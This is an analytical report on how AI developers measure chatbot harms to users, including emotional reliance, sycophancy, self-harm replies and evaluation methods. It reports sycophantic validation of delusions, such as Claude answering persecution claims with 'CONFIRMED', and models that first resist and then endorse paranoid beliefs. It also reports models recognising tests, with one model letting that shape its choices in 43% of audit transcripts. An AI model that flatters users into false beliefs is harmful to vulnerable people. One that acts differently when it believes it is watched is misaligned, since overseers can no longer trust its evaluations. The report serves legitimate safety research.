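| Fall in undesired replies | Automated test | Live traffic | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | about 95% | about 80% | 42% |
| Psychosis and mania | about 90% | 65% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | about 61% | 65% | 52% |
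| Compared with | GPT-5, August | GPT-5, August | GPT-4o |

The percentages in the automated-test column are calculated from the scores. On emotional reliance, the share of failed replies fell from 0.493 to 0.024, a 95% drop. OpenAI did not give the size of these tests in the system card, but it said in its announcement that each had more than 1,000 conversations, so chance explains little of the drop.

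The difference in baselines doesn't explain why the clinicians found a smaller gain, unless the August version of GPT-5 was much worse than GPT-4o on the conversations they read. The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o instead of the August version. This should have made their figure the largest of the three, since OpenAI had said in August that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer poor replies than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. If GPT-4o gave 100 poor replies, the August version would have given about 75, and a 65% fall from there leaves about 26. On those figures, the clinicians should have seen a fall of about 74%, but they saw 39%.

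The reported gains differ partly because the automated tests use hard cases, which exaggerate a new model's gain. The gains also depend on the choice of test, even within one subject. The two self-harm tests in the OpenAI system card show falls of 47% and 44%, compared with the 61% in the announcement.

The automated graders and the clinicians may also have applied different standards. OpenAI's announcement described the automated scores as the share of replies "compliant with our desired behavior". The system card reports the same scores as not_unsafe, a lower standard that any reply within policy meets. Clinicians judged whether a reply was desirable. Both sets of results could be accurate for the same replies, as in this invented example.

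| Invented example, 100 replies each | Breaks policy | Allowed but poor | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| New model | 3 | 37 | 60 |

Breaches fall by 94%, from 50 to 3. Undesired replies, which include merely poor replies as well as breaches, fall by 43%, from 70 to 40. This difference would arise if training turned many harmful replies into stiff or evasive ones.

Random mistakes by the clinicians could also have shrunk their figure. If they misjudged 15% of replies, a true 95% fall in failing replies, from 20% of all replies to 1%, would look like a 46% fall. The mistakes would shrink the figure less if GPT-4o's true failure rate were higher than 20%.

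A similar effect could explain why the traffic figure for emotional reliance is lower than the test figure. If undesired replies fell from 10 to 1 per 100,000, but the grader wrongly flagged another 1.25 per 100,000 both before and after, the measured rate would fall from 11.25 to 2.25, a drop of 80% when the true drop was 90%.

The three figures are closest on self-harm, where OpenAI had worked the longest and where people probably agree most about what a good reply contains. They are furthest apart on emotional reliance, the vaguest of the three subjects. Different standards across the measures could explain this pattern, but a flawed grader would probably also do worst on the vaguest subject.

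One experiment would largely settle why the reported gains differ. OpenAI already had the models, conversations and clinicians it needed, and could have had GPT-4o and both versions of GPT-5 reply to the same conversations, half of them hard cases and half a random sample of flagged traffic. Clinicians who didn't know which model wrote each reply would judge whether it broke the policy and whether it was good, and the grader would judge the same two things. If the grader and the clinicians found similar falls in failures, the published gap came from differences in samples, baselines and standards. If they still disagreed about which replies broke the policy, the grader would be the most likely cause of the gap.

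Until somebody does this, the clinicians' 42% is the safest figure to quote for emotional reliance, because people judged the replies directly. But it covers only difficult conversations, so we can infer little from it about everyday ones.

### A/B tests and routing

OpenAI took similar measurements during A/B tests before it released GPT-5.1 in November 2025. For each change, it published only the direction and how confident it was in that change.

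| GPT-5.1 against its predecessor | Hard-case test | A/B test | Confidence in A/B result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant, emotional reliance | Worse | Worse | Low |
| Thinking, emotional reliance | Worse | Better | High |
| Instant, mental health | Worse | Slightly better | Low |
| Thinking, mental health | Better | Slightly better | Low |

The A/B results for self-harm, neutral for Instant and better for Thinking, also had low confidence.

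If one reply in 10,000 is undesired and each group in the test receives 100,000 replies, a developer can expect about ten undesired replies per group. The 95% confidence interval around a count of ten runs from about 5 to 18. If the new model gave 15 undesired replies and the old one gave 10, a 50% increase, the developer would still have no good reason to believe the difference was real.

The one confident result, that GPT-5.1 Thinking improved on emotional reliance among real users, conflicts with the hard-case test, where the model got worse. OpenAI said the two methods measure different things, since the test approximates the worst case and the A/B test reflects what people actually do. That is fair, but it also means a developer can nearly always find one measure that favors a release.

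After a launch, the estimates become more precise as the number of conversations grows. If the results are poor, OpenAI may route more conversations to safer models, as it has done with sensitive messages since September 2025.

Routing also depends on a classifier, so it has a milder form of the base-rate problem. In the invented example, 88% of the people the classifier flagged would not be attached to ChatGPT. That many false alarms would ruin an estimate of prevalence but may be tolerable for routing, because a user flagged by mistake only gets a reply from a different model, while a miss may leave somebody in distress with the wrong one. False alarms still had a downside, since many users who had chosen GPT-4o objected to the switch.

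Routing also makes the traffic figures harder to interpret. OpenAI credited the 65% fall in undesired replies about self-harm to "additional safeguards and the improved model", so readers can't tell from that figure how much of the gain came from training.

### Safety summaries

A classifier that reads one conversation at a time will miss a danger that is visible only across several. In May 2026 OpenAI introduced safety summaries, short factual notes about earlier conversations that ChatGPT can use when a serious risk arises. A model trained for safety reasoning writes the notes. OpenAI keeps them for a limited, unspecified time and says it doesn't use them for general memory or personalization. Psychiatrists and psychologists from its physician network advised on when to create a note, how much earlier context to include and how long to consider it.

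A user might write on Monday about wanting to die, then ask on Thursday, in a new chat, how much of a common medicine is dangerous. On its own, the second question looks like ordinary caution. If ChatGPT has a note about Monday's chat, it can withhold the amount and ask how the user is doing.

In tests across several conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI reported that safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. It gave no starting rates, so a 39% improvement could mean a rise from 50% to about 70% or from 20% to 28%. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy, but OpenAI did not say who or what assigned the scores. The accuracy score is more worrying because a false note that someone is suicidal would affect later conversations in which that person expressed no suicidal thoughts.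 Users showed no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without the notes.

The notes don't cover emotional reliance, and neither do the training changes announced with them. OpenAI named biology and cybersecurity as possible extensions. Dependence develops over weeks and many separate chats, so it seems to need this kind of context more than most risks do. But there is a reasonable case against keeping notes on it, because a file on how attached someone has become is more intrusive than a short-lived note about a suicide threat, and far more people would have one. By September 2026, OpenAI was testing GPT-6 Astra on self-harm and violence with a similar safeguard, which it called "safety context".

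### Forecasting behavior by replaying conversations

An A/B test still exposes some users to an untested model. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (June 2026) describes a way to estimate, before release, how often a model will give undesired replies. OpenAI takes a random sample of recent conversations, removes identifying details, cuts each one off after a user message, and has the new model write the next reply. Graders then count the undesired replies. After the release, OpenAI runs the same graders on real traffic and compares the result with the estimate.

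Replaying conversations avoids the main weakness of the hard-case tests, because nobody selects the conversations for their difficulty. A model is also less likely to notice that it is being tested. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real traffic and nearly 100% of the conventional tests. The conventional tests mostly covered coding, mathematics and scheming, so the result doesn't show that a model would recognize a conversation with a simulated lonely user as a test so easily.

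In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues compare the forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehavior with the real rates, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They revised their forecasts for GPT-5.4 Thinking after its release, but froze them before looking at the real rates. The typical forecast was wrong by a factor of about 1.5. For nine kinds of forbidden content, the researchers also compared replaying conversations with the hard-case tests across three releases. Where the real rate had changed by at least half, replaying predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, and the hard-case tests did so in 7.

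That lends some support to OpenAI's practice of discounting poor scores on hard cases. But the nine kinds of content don't include emotional reliance or mental health, and the forecast for GPT-5.4 failed on both.

| Undesired replies per 100,000 | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Mental health | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |

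Williams and colleagues defined a failure on emotional reliance as a reply that encourages harmful dependency, exclusivity or manipulation. The forecast failure rate for GPT-5.4 was slightly lower than GPT-5.2's, but the actual rate was about two and a half times GPT-5.2's and three times the forecast. In a sample of about 700,000 conversations, the actual rate corresponds to about 225 replies, far too many for the rise to be due to chance. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 would have given a better forecast on both subjects.

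The researchers traced most of their largest errors to differences between the replay system and the real ChatGPT, which engineers can probably fix. Emotional reliance may be harder to measure because the method replays only a single reply. Like the tests on saved conversations, it would not detect a new model gradually drawing people in. OpenAI said that simulating several turns had not meaningfully improved its estimates in early experiments, but that statement was about its results overall, not emotional reliance specifically.

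The users may also have changed. The GPT-5.2 conversations date from before OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, and those with GPT-5.4 begin on 12 March, the day after OpenAI removed the warmer GPT-5.1. If some of the people most attached to those models moved to GPT-5.4 Thinking, their conversations would have been unlike any in the replayed sample. This is a guess, but OpenAI could check it by comparing those who switched with everyone else.

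The study covers only the reasoning models, but most people talk to the Instant models. It also leaves out users who don't let OpenAI train on their data, conversations with attached files, and temporary chats, which people who confide in ChatGPT may be especially likely to use. The method cannot measure behavior rarer than about one message in 200,000.

OpenAI had already begun to use such estimates in its releases. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) includes rates based on replayed GPT-5.4 conversations and warns that the process is experimental and sometimes has significant biases.

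Outsiders can use a rougher version of this method with public conversations. Williams and colleagues tested it on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, and the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. An independent tester could use the public version to compare companies that publish no rates, although conversations from 2023 contain little of the long, intimate use that caused concern in 2025.

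## The expert council and what it can decide

OpenAI can measure live conversations to estimate how often ChatGPT encourages dependence, but people still have to decide how much is acceptable and whether a new feature is worth the added risk. On 14 October 2025, OpenAI introduced its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI to advise on these questions. As far as OpenAI has disclosed, the council can advise but cannot block anything. Three months later, its members reportedly objected to a plan for erotic chats, and OpenAI went ahead with it.

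### Members and remit

OpenAI had consulted many of the experts informally earlier in 2025. It then looked for more people in psychology, psychiatry and human-computer interaction, and the council ended up with eight members.

| Founding member | Affiliation | Field |
|---|---|---|
| David Bickham | Boston Children's Hospital, Harvard Medical School | Social media and young people's mental health |
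| Mathilde Cerioli | everyone.AI, a nonprofit | AI and child development |
| Munmun De Choudhury | Georgia Tech | Online technology and mental health |
| Tracy Dennis-Tiwary | Hunter College, Arcade Therapeutics | Digital games for mental health |
| Sara Johansen | Stanford University | Psychiatry and digital mental health |
| David Mohr | Northwestern University | Technology to prevent and treat depression and anxiety |
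| Andrew Przybylski | University of Oxford | Video games, social media and wellbeing |
| Robert K. Ross | Formerly The California Endowment, a health foundation | Pediatrics and public health |

The council's expertise leans toward young people and their use of technology. For example, Georgia Tech (2025) reported that OpenAI invited De Choudhury because she knows how digital resources affect young people's mental health. This focus made sense for OpenAI because many teenagers use its chatbot, though most of the people in the 2025 accounts of delusion were adults.

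Critics noted that the council had no specialist in suicide prevention, according to ICT&Health's *OpenAI establishes welfare council for ChatGPT*, although Adam Raine's parents had sued OpenAI over his suicide two months earlier. OpenAI said in its announcement that it was also working with clinicians from its Global Physician Network, whose skills included crisis intervention. So the company had access to such expertise, but not on the council it had asked to discuss its overall approach.

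Physicians in the network write and rate replies, while OpenAI asked the council to "advise us, pose questions and help define" healthy interactions with AI for people of all ages. The council's remit covers ChatGPT and the video generator Sora. According to a New York Times passage quoted by Georgia Tech, the council advises OpenAI's policy team.

The members first met in person as a council in the week before the announcement. OpenAI promised "regular check-ins" and "recurring meetings" but did not say how often they would happen. It wrote that "we remain responsible for the decisions we make", but did not mention pay, minutes, terms of office, or what would happen if the members opposed a launch. Whether OpenAI discloses the members' pay matters more than whether it pays them, because either arrangement can affect their advice. A paid adviser may be slower to criticize the company, and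 an unpaid one may not have time to read a few hundred conversations before giving an opinion.

By June 2026, OpenAI's page listed six members. Johansen and Przybylski were missing, and the page did not mention the change. In August, OpenAI's *Working with the American Psychological Association on youth mental health and AI* (2026) quoted a Dr. Sara Johansen as the company's head of mental health and well-being product policy. She is presumably the same person, though OpenAI did not say so. If she is, she probably has more say over ChatGPT than she had as an adviser, but she no longer gives an outsider's view. Her departure would also leave the council without a psychiatrist, judging by OpenAI's descriptions of the other members.

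### Parental controls and trusted contacts

The best-documented influence is on parental controls, which let parents link their account to a teenager's and get a notice if the teenager seems to be in acute distress. OpenAI consulted individual members about which controls to build first and how to notify parents. It said their feedback shaped the tone of the notices, which were meant to feel caring and respectful to both teenagers and their families.

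OpenAI received this advice before the council first met in October. It had said on 2 September that it would launch the controls within a month, so it was asking some future members how to carry out a decision it had already made. Such advice can still be valuable, since a badly worded message to a frightened parent could make the situation worse.

However, a notice's wording can help parents only if they receive it. In October 2026 the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reported that testers had explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new parent-linked accounts without triggering an alert. There is no indication that the council's members advised on the detection system, so this failure is weak evidence about the quality of their advice.

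*Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, May 2026) also credits the council. Trusted Contact lets an adult user name another adult, such as a friend or relative, who must accept the invitation within a week. If an automated system detects that the user may be discussing self-harm in a seriously worrying way, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person. A small team of trained reviewers then looks at the case. If they agree that the danger may be serious, the contact receives a short message with the general reason for concern but no transcript. OpenAI aims to finish each review in under an hour.

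The company described this work as "informed by" the physician network and the council, and quoted De Choudhury, still a council member, calling the feature "a step forward to human empowerment". It didn't say what the council had changed. OpenAI's September 2025 plan had already included connecting users to trusted contacts, as Becker's Behavioral Health reported at the time.

OpenAI also said that early discussions covered what wellbeing is and how ChatGPT might improve people's lives. ICT&Health reported that the first meeting focused mainly on possible benefits, including how a chatbot might strengthen social connections. OpenAI has not published a definition of wellbeing from these talks.

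### No published link to the graders

A grader for emotional reliance needs a definition of healthy interaction. The council could in principle help decide, for instance, whether ChatGPT should encourage a lonely user to keep talking or to call a friend, and OpenAI could turn the answer into a grading criterion. But OpenAI has not said that council members have any role in its model grading, such as writing or reviewing criteria, reading the taxonomies, checking a grader's verdicts or setting the score a model needs for release.

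OpenAI released its safer version of GPT-5 Instant on 3 October 2025, a few days before the council first met, so the council as a body cannot have shaped that model's training. Individual members might have contributed informally, but OpenAI credits the work to the more than 170 clinicians. It credits MentalHealthBench to licensed experts, who may include some council members.

The council may still have had an effect. Its advice could have changed a policy, and the policy could later have changed a grader's instructions, without anyone recording where the idea came from. But outsiders cannot treat the council's existence as evidence that the graders are sound. The inter-rater agreement that OpenAI published for its clinicians, whatever its weaknesses, is better evidence than any adviser's reputation.

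### The dispute over adult content

Within hours of introducing the council, Altman wrote on X that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults who had verified their age. He had not warned his staff, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarizes a March 2026 Wall Street Journal investigation. He presented the plan as a way to "treat adult users like adults". *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) describes Altman's defiant response to the criticism that followed.

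One serious argument for Altman's position is that erotic fiction is legal for adults in most countries, so a company that forbids it is making a moral choice for hundreds of millions of people. But the advisers objected mainly over attachment and age checks. Unlike a novel, a chatbot can reply to its users and remember them the next day, and OpenAI had spent much of 2025 trying to stop ChatGPT from fostering this kind of attachment.

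According to The Decoder, OpenAI briefed the council on the plan in January 2026. The members unanimously objected that erotic chats could foster unhealthy emotional dependence and that minors would find ways around the age checks. One member pointed to users who had killed themselves after becoming deeply attached to ChatGPT, and said the feature could turn it into a "sexy suicide coach". By then the members knew that OpenAI meant to go ahead regardless of their views.

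The Decoder's introduction calls this a unanimous vote, but the body of the article describes only unanimous opposition. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* describes a warning from all eight members. It's therefore unclear whether the council holds formal votes, and even a formal vote would not have bound OpenAI.

OpenAI's own evidence supported both objections. Its age-detection system had at times classified about 12% of minors as adults. At that rate, adult mode would be open to about 12 million of the roughly 100 million users under 18 each week. Employees had also warned of compulsive use, a drift toward more extreme material, and chats that displaced real social and romantic relationships. The last concern is close to OpenAI's definition of emotional reliance. OpenAI was struggling to permit erotica while reliably blocking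 scenes of abuse, and planned to allow only text at launch.

Ryan Beiermeister, who led product policy at OpenAI, had raised concerns about adult mode too, and lost her job soon afterward. OpenAI told the Journal that her departure was unrelated to those concerns and followed an allegation of discrimination, which she called "absolutely false", according to TechRadar. The public evidence does not show why she left. She and the council were both responsible for pointing out risks, but their concerns did not stop the project at the time.

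In early March, OpenAI postponed the planned first-quarter launch of adult mode to concentrate on work that mattered to more users. In a statement to the Journal, quoted by Futurism, it said that it still believed in treating adults like adults but that "getting the experience right will take more time". On 25 March, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the feature indefinitely. According to Android Authority, the company wanted to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding whether to release it.

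The council's contribution to the reversal is unclear. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) lists advisers among those whose resistance ended the plan. Drawing on the same Financial Times report, heise online's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode* attributes the decision to investors' criticism and internal resistance, and adds that the risk was large and the commercial benefit small. OpenAI was also cutting other projects that week, including Sora.

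The council's objection alone seems not to have been enough. OpenAI continued for about two months after hearing it, and stopped once there were also objections from investors and staff, as well as technical problems. Still, OpenAI said it was waiting because it needed to understand emotional attachment first, which is close to what the council had told it in January. The members may have supplied an argument that persuaded the company only once others had their own reasons to agree.

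### What a binding body could do

Clinical trials have stricter rules. In the United States, an ethics committee called an institutional review board must approve a trial of a new drug before the first patient enrolls, with narrow exceptions such as emergencies. The board can demand changes, refuse approval, or suspend a trial that causes unexpected serious harm. The hospital or company running the trial cannot overrule a refusal. The board must keep minutes that record its votes and its reasons for requiring changes, and members with a conflict of interest may not vote. The minutes are usually not public, but federal inspectors can read them.

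A council with similar powers could have halted adult mode in January 2026 until OpenAI showed, for example, that its age checks misclassified far fewer minors. Under the existing arrangement, OpenAI had to hear the objection but could proceed without resolving it.

A veto would not catch every failure, because a board can judge only what a company shows it. A board that saw only the favorable test results for the sycophantic update of April 2025 might well have approved its launch. Approval also takes time, so a board that had to review every change could have delayed the safer model of 3 October. A veto would probably make more sense for new features with a known risk of dependence, such as erotica, while routine updates could be approved based on published test scores.

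OpenAI already has a more powerful body for general safety, the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. The foundation says the committee "provides governance over safety and security practices across all of OpenAI". In 2024 OpenAI said the committee could delay a model's release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. The council could gain some influence if its members had a right to take objections to this committee, but OpenAI has not announced such a right.

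OpenAI has also been more specific about its terms with other outsiders. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, introduced four organizations that will examine OpenAI's models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. It includes protocols for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest, observing cooling-off periods and publishing results. OpenAI could adopt similar terms for the council without giving it a veto. The public would then not have to rely on a newspaper for information like the council's unanimous opposition to a product, which was reported two months late.

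## What Anthropic, Google, Meta and other developers disclosed

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, began testing its models for sycophancy in 2022, before it had released any to the public. Like OpenAI, it uses language models to grade the replies. It lets outsiders inspect and rerun some of its graders, which OpenAI mostly does not do. OpenAI confirmed that it used a sycophancy score as a reward in training GPT-5, but Anthropic did not say in its main report on user wellbeing that it had done the same with Claude.

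### Anthropic's tests of December 2025

In that report, published in December 2025, Anthropic gave results on suicide and self-harm and on sycophancy. It tested Claude's replies about suicide and self-harm without the system prompt, to see the model's own tendencies more clearly.

| Share of appropriate responses | Opus 4.1 | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm, one message with clear risk | 97.2% | 99.3% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
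| Suicide and self-harm, many turns | 56% | | 78% | 86% |
| Suicide and self-harm, old conversation continued | 36% | | 73% | 91% |
| Sycophancy, old conversation continued | | 37% | 16.5% | 10% |

All four Claude models, including the older Opus 4.1, did well on single messages, and they refused fewer than one in a thousand harmless requests, such as questions about suicide prevention research. Longer conversations were much harder. Opus 4.5 failed on 1.4% of the single messages but in 14% of the conversations with many turns. Length may not explain all of the difference, because the longer test also measures whether Claude asks clarifying questions and offers help without being overbearing.

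For the third test, Anthropic took real conversations users had shared through its feedback button and had a newer model continue them. The newer model treats the older model's replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them. OpenAI's test on saved conversations works the same way and has the same weakness. If Opus 4.1 wrote some of the poor replies Anthropic collected, the rise from 36% to 91% exaggerates the improvement.

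The models did much worse on sycophancy. Opus 4.5 changed course in only 10% of conversations, but some may have needed little correction, because Anthropic used a broad set of old conversations without picking out those that had gone wrong. The differences between models are more informative. Haiku 4.5 changed course almost four times as often, which Anthropic explained by saying it had trained Haiku to push back more. Testers sometimes found this excessive, so Anthropic reduced the tendency in Opus. OpenAI faced the same choice when users complained that GPT-5 was cold.

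Anthropic also runs a classifier on live conversations to detect signs of suicidal thoughts, including in fiction. If it detects any, the user sees a banner offering a helpline or a chat with a trained person. ThroughLine, a company that maintains a directory of crisis services in more than 170 countries, supplies the contacts. Anthropic had also begun working with the International Association for Suicide Prevention, which was gathering advice from clinicians, researchers and people who had been suicidal. Both partnerships concern suicide and self-harm. Anthropic did not credit clinicians with writing its criteria for sycophancy or delusion.

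### Petri and the automated audit

Anthropic uses an automated audit to test for sycophancy. One Claude model plays out a worrying scenario with the tested model over dozens of exchanges. Another model grades the transcript, and staff spot-check its grades. The three Claude 4.5 models scored 70% to 85% lower than Opus 4.1 on both sycophancy and encouragement of delusion. Anthropic published only relative scores, so readers can't tell how often any of the models misbehaved.

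In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a free version of the audit that anyone can run on any language model. A test begins with a seed, a short description of a situation. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* lists a seed about sycophancy toward a user in a manic episode. The auditor invents the user, writes a system prompt and starts the conversation. If the tested model resists, the auditor can rewind the conversation and try something else. At the end, the judge scores the transcript against a rubric that lists each behavior separately.

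Anthropic defines sycophancy in Petri as putting agreement ahead of accuracy, or giving excessive praise and validation. Encouragement of user delusion is a separate item, reserved for serious delusions. A model that calls a weak novel a masterpiece should do badly on sycophancy. If it also agrees that the characters are sending the author secret messages, it should do badly on both items.

Because the judge reads the whole conversation, it can catch a bad ending that follows a long run of good replies, which OpenAI's message-by-message scores can hide. But because the auditor can rewind and try again, Petri finds failures without measuring how common they are. If a model gives in to a delusional user 10% of the time, an auditor that gets five independent attempts will make it give in at least once in 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41% of conversations.

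Anthropic first tried Petri on 14 leading models with 111 seeds. In November 2025 it reported that its 4.5 models did better on sycophancy than every other leading model it tested. This result deserves some suspicion because Anthropic designed the test, especially if one of its own models was the judge. Graders from different companies ranked models almost identically in *HealthBench-Psych*, which suggests that favoritism need not be a large problem, though that benchmark has much more specific criteria. Anyone can check the result by rerunning Petri with another judge. Anthropic has since handed the tool over to Meridian Labs, which develops it with testers from the UK's AI Security Institute and offers more than 170 seeds.

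### What Anthropic and OpenAI found in each other's models

In June and July 2025, before Petri's release, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models, with some external safeguards relaxed. Both published their results in August.

OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 on conflicting instructions, jailbreaks, hallucination and scheming. OpenAI's half of the exercise did not cover sycophancy, although it came four months after the GPT-4o update. OpenAI had a sycophancy evaluation by the time it released GPT-5 in early August, but it reported no Claude scores on it.

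Anthropic tested for sycophancy by having automated agents based on Claude hold long conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini and its own models. According to an unofficial summary, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, every model was sycophantic to some degree. In the most worrying cases, a model at first resisted a simulated user's paranoid beliefs but later validated them. Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 did this most often. eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other's AI* also singled out these two models and noted that the problem was worse in longer conversations. OpenAI's o3 was the least sycophantic model.

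Anthropic relied heavily on Claude models to summarize and score the conversations, which could have biased the results in Claude's favor, but the Claude graders ranked one of Anthropic's own models among the worst. The scenarios were artificial. Anthropic's testing setup may also have put OpenAI's reasoning models at a disadvantage, which makes o3's good result more convincing. The exercise predated GPT-5 and the Claude 4.5 models, and it did not estimate how often any model validates delusions in ordinary use.

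### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, an Anthropic study of ordinary use, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for what they call situational disempowerment. This occurs when a conversation leaves someone holding false beliefs, making value judgments that are not really their own, or acting against their own values.

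A transcript rarely reveals a person's values or what they did next, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, filtered out conversations with no relevance, such as purely technical work. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on three kinds of potential harm:

- **Reality distortion.** A severe case is one in which Claude confirms a delusion or supplies invented information.
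- **Value judgment distortion.** In a severe case, the user systematically leaves moral judgments to Claude.
- **Action distortion.** In a severe case, the user hands over many decisions in different parts of life.

The grader also rated four conditions that might make harm more likely: treating Claude as an authority, attachment, dependence and vulnerability. Severe attachment means the user's identity has become bound up with the AI, and severe dependence means the user cannot get through the day without it. The researchers published the grader's full instructions, so other developers can apply the same definitions to their own conversations.

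They also compared the grader's ratings with people's, and over 95% were within one level of the human rating. That is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, because a grader that rated every conversation "mild" would meet it for all but the severe cases.

Severe potential for reality distortion, the most common of the three severe harms, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. If the grader wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes would account for about two-thirds of the figure. The initial filter missed about a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe ratings, which biased the figure downward. Sharma and colleagues say the study offers a broad picture, not precise rates.

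The differences between topics are probably more reliable than the overall rate. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three harms, compared with less than 1% of those on software. Reality distortion arose mainly through sycophantic agreement, and Claude seldom invented facts. In one group of conversations, Claude answered claims of persecution with words such as "CONFIRMED", and users built more elaborate theories on each reply.

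Some conversations also contained signs of actual harm. The grader flagged 0.048% of conversations as ones where users had adopted a false belief and acted on it, and 0.018% as ones where they had acted against their values. Some of these users had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted and immediately regretted it. The researchers regard these rates as minimums, because most people who regret following a chatbot's advice have no reason to return to say so.

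The study is also Anthropic's most detailed account of dependence. In about a quarter of 3,850 conversations with moderate or severe dependence, the user had no support from other people or had rejected it. Users with moderate or severe attachment most often treated Claude as a substitute therapist or a romantic partner. These figures are counts of conversations, so the same person could appear many times. They cannot be compared with OpenAI's estimate of attachment, which counts weekly users.

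The researchers applied the same grader to more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The share of thumbs-up was higher than average in conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms, and in those where the user had already adopted a false belief. It was well below average where users had made value judgments or taken actions that did not fit their own values, often because they had come to regret doing so.

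This result helps explain why the thumbs signal in GPT-4o's April 2025 update backfired. People reward a reply that confirms a false belief because they do not know the belief is false. However, each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful Claude.

Moderate and severe cases also became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The researchers did not attribute the rise to the new models, because it continued over several months and the mix of people who chose to leave ratings may have changed.

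### What is known about Claude's training

Anthropic wrote in its December report that it uses reinforcement learning to train Claude to respond well to people who are suicidal or harming themselves. It defines a good response using feedback collected from people and data it generates from its own ideas about Claude's character. In-house experts advise on how Claude should behave. The report describes the judge in the automated audit only as a tool for testing models.

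Developers usually train chatbots on human feedback through a preference model, a language model that learns from people's choices between replies and then scores new ones. Unlike the graders described above, it has no written criteria, so it can learn people's taste for flattery without anyone intending it. Sharma and colleagues tested whether this had happened with one of Anthropic's preference models. They had Claude write 3,600 conversations that might lead a model to give a disempowering reply and kept the 360 most likely to do so. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each, and the researchers selected the reply the preference model scored highest from samples of increasing size. Choosing from more replies imitates stronger training, since both favor replies that the preference model scores highly.

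Suppose that half of the replies to a prompt are disempowering. A preference model that always avoided them would select one from a sample of four only if all four were disempowering, which happens about 6% of the time. A model whose scores were unrelated to disempowerment would select a disempowering reply half the time, whatever the sample size. Anthropic's preference model was close to the second case. Training with it would probably not have made Claude more disempowering on these prompts, but it would not have fixed the problem.

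The researchers concluded that preference models should explicitly take users' empowerment into account. Their own grader suggests this would be hard, because it gave different verdicts on replies with no apparent difference. It also sometimes passed one reply and failed another with the same advice only because the first added a phrase such as "but you know best". If Anthropic used this grader as a reward, Claude could learn to add such phrases without changing its advice.

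Later in 2026 Anthropic came closer to linking its measurements with training. It used a classifier to find requests for personal guidance among about 639,000 conversations from March and April, each from a different user. It also prepared training data on guidance for two models, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. In conversations about relationships, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6, and it improved on other subjects too. The new data may well have helped, but the two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison cannot show how much of the improvement came from the data.

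### Wellbeing results in the 2026 system cards

Anthropic includes user wellbeing among the standard safety tests in its system cards, and most of its 2026 summaries reported little change. It described Claude Sonnet 5 as similar to its previous models and Opus 5 as comparable to Opus 4.8. In its *System Card* (2026) of 22 September, Anthropic called Opus 5.5's mental health results comparable to those of Opus 5. A series of such comparisons can hide a slow decline. If each of four models does two points worse than the one before, each may seem comparable to its predecessor, but the last is eight points below the starting point.

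Anthropic reported less favorable results in two cards. In June, it found that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had become worse in some respects at discussing suicide and self-harm. It said that changes to its website's system prompt had largely dealt with this and with some weaknesses in child safety. System prompt changes tend to be weaker than post-training, as OpenAI had noted of GPT-5, and they do not reach people who use the same model through another company's app unless that company writes similar instructions. In September, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1's results across its standard safety tests, including wellbeing, as mixed compared with Mythos 5's.

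Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November. They are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. The automated audit became harder to interpret with this model. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity and found that it appeared to treat the situation as a test, and to let that influence a real choice, in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5.

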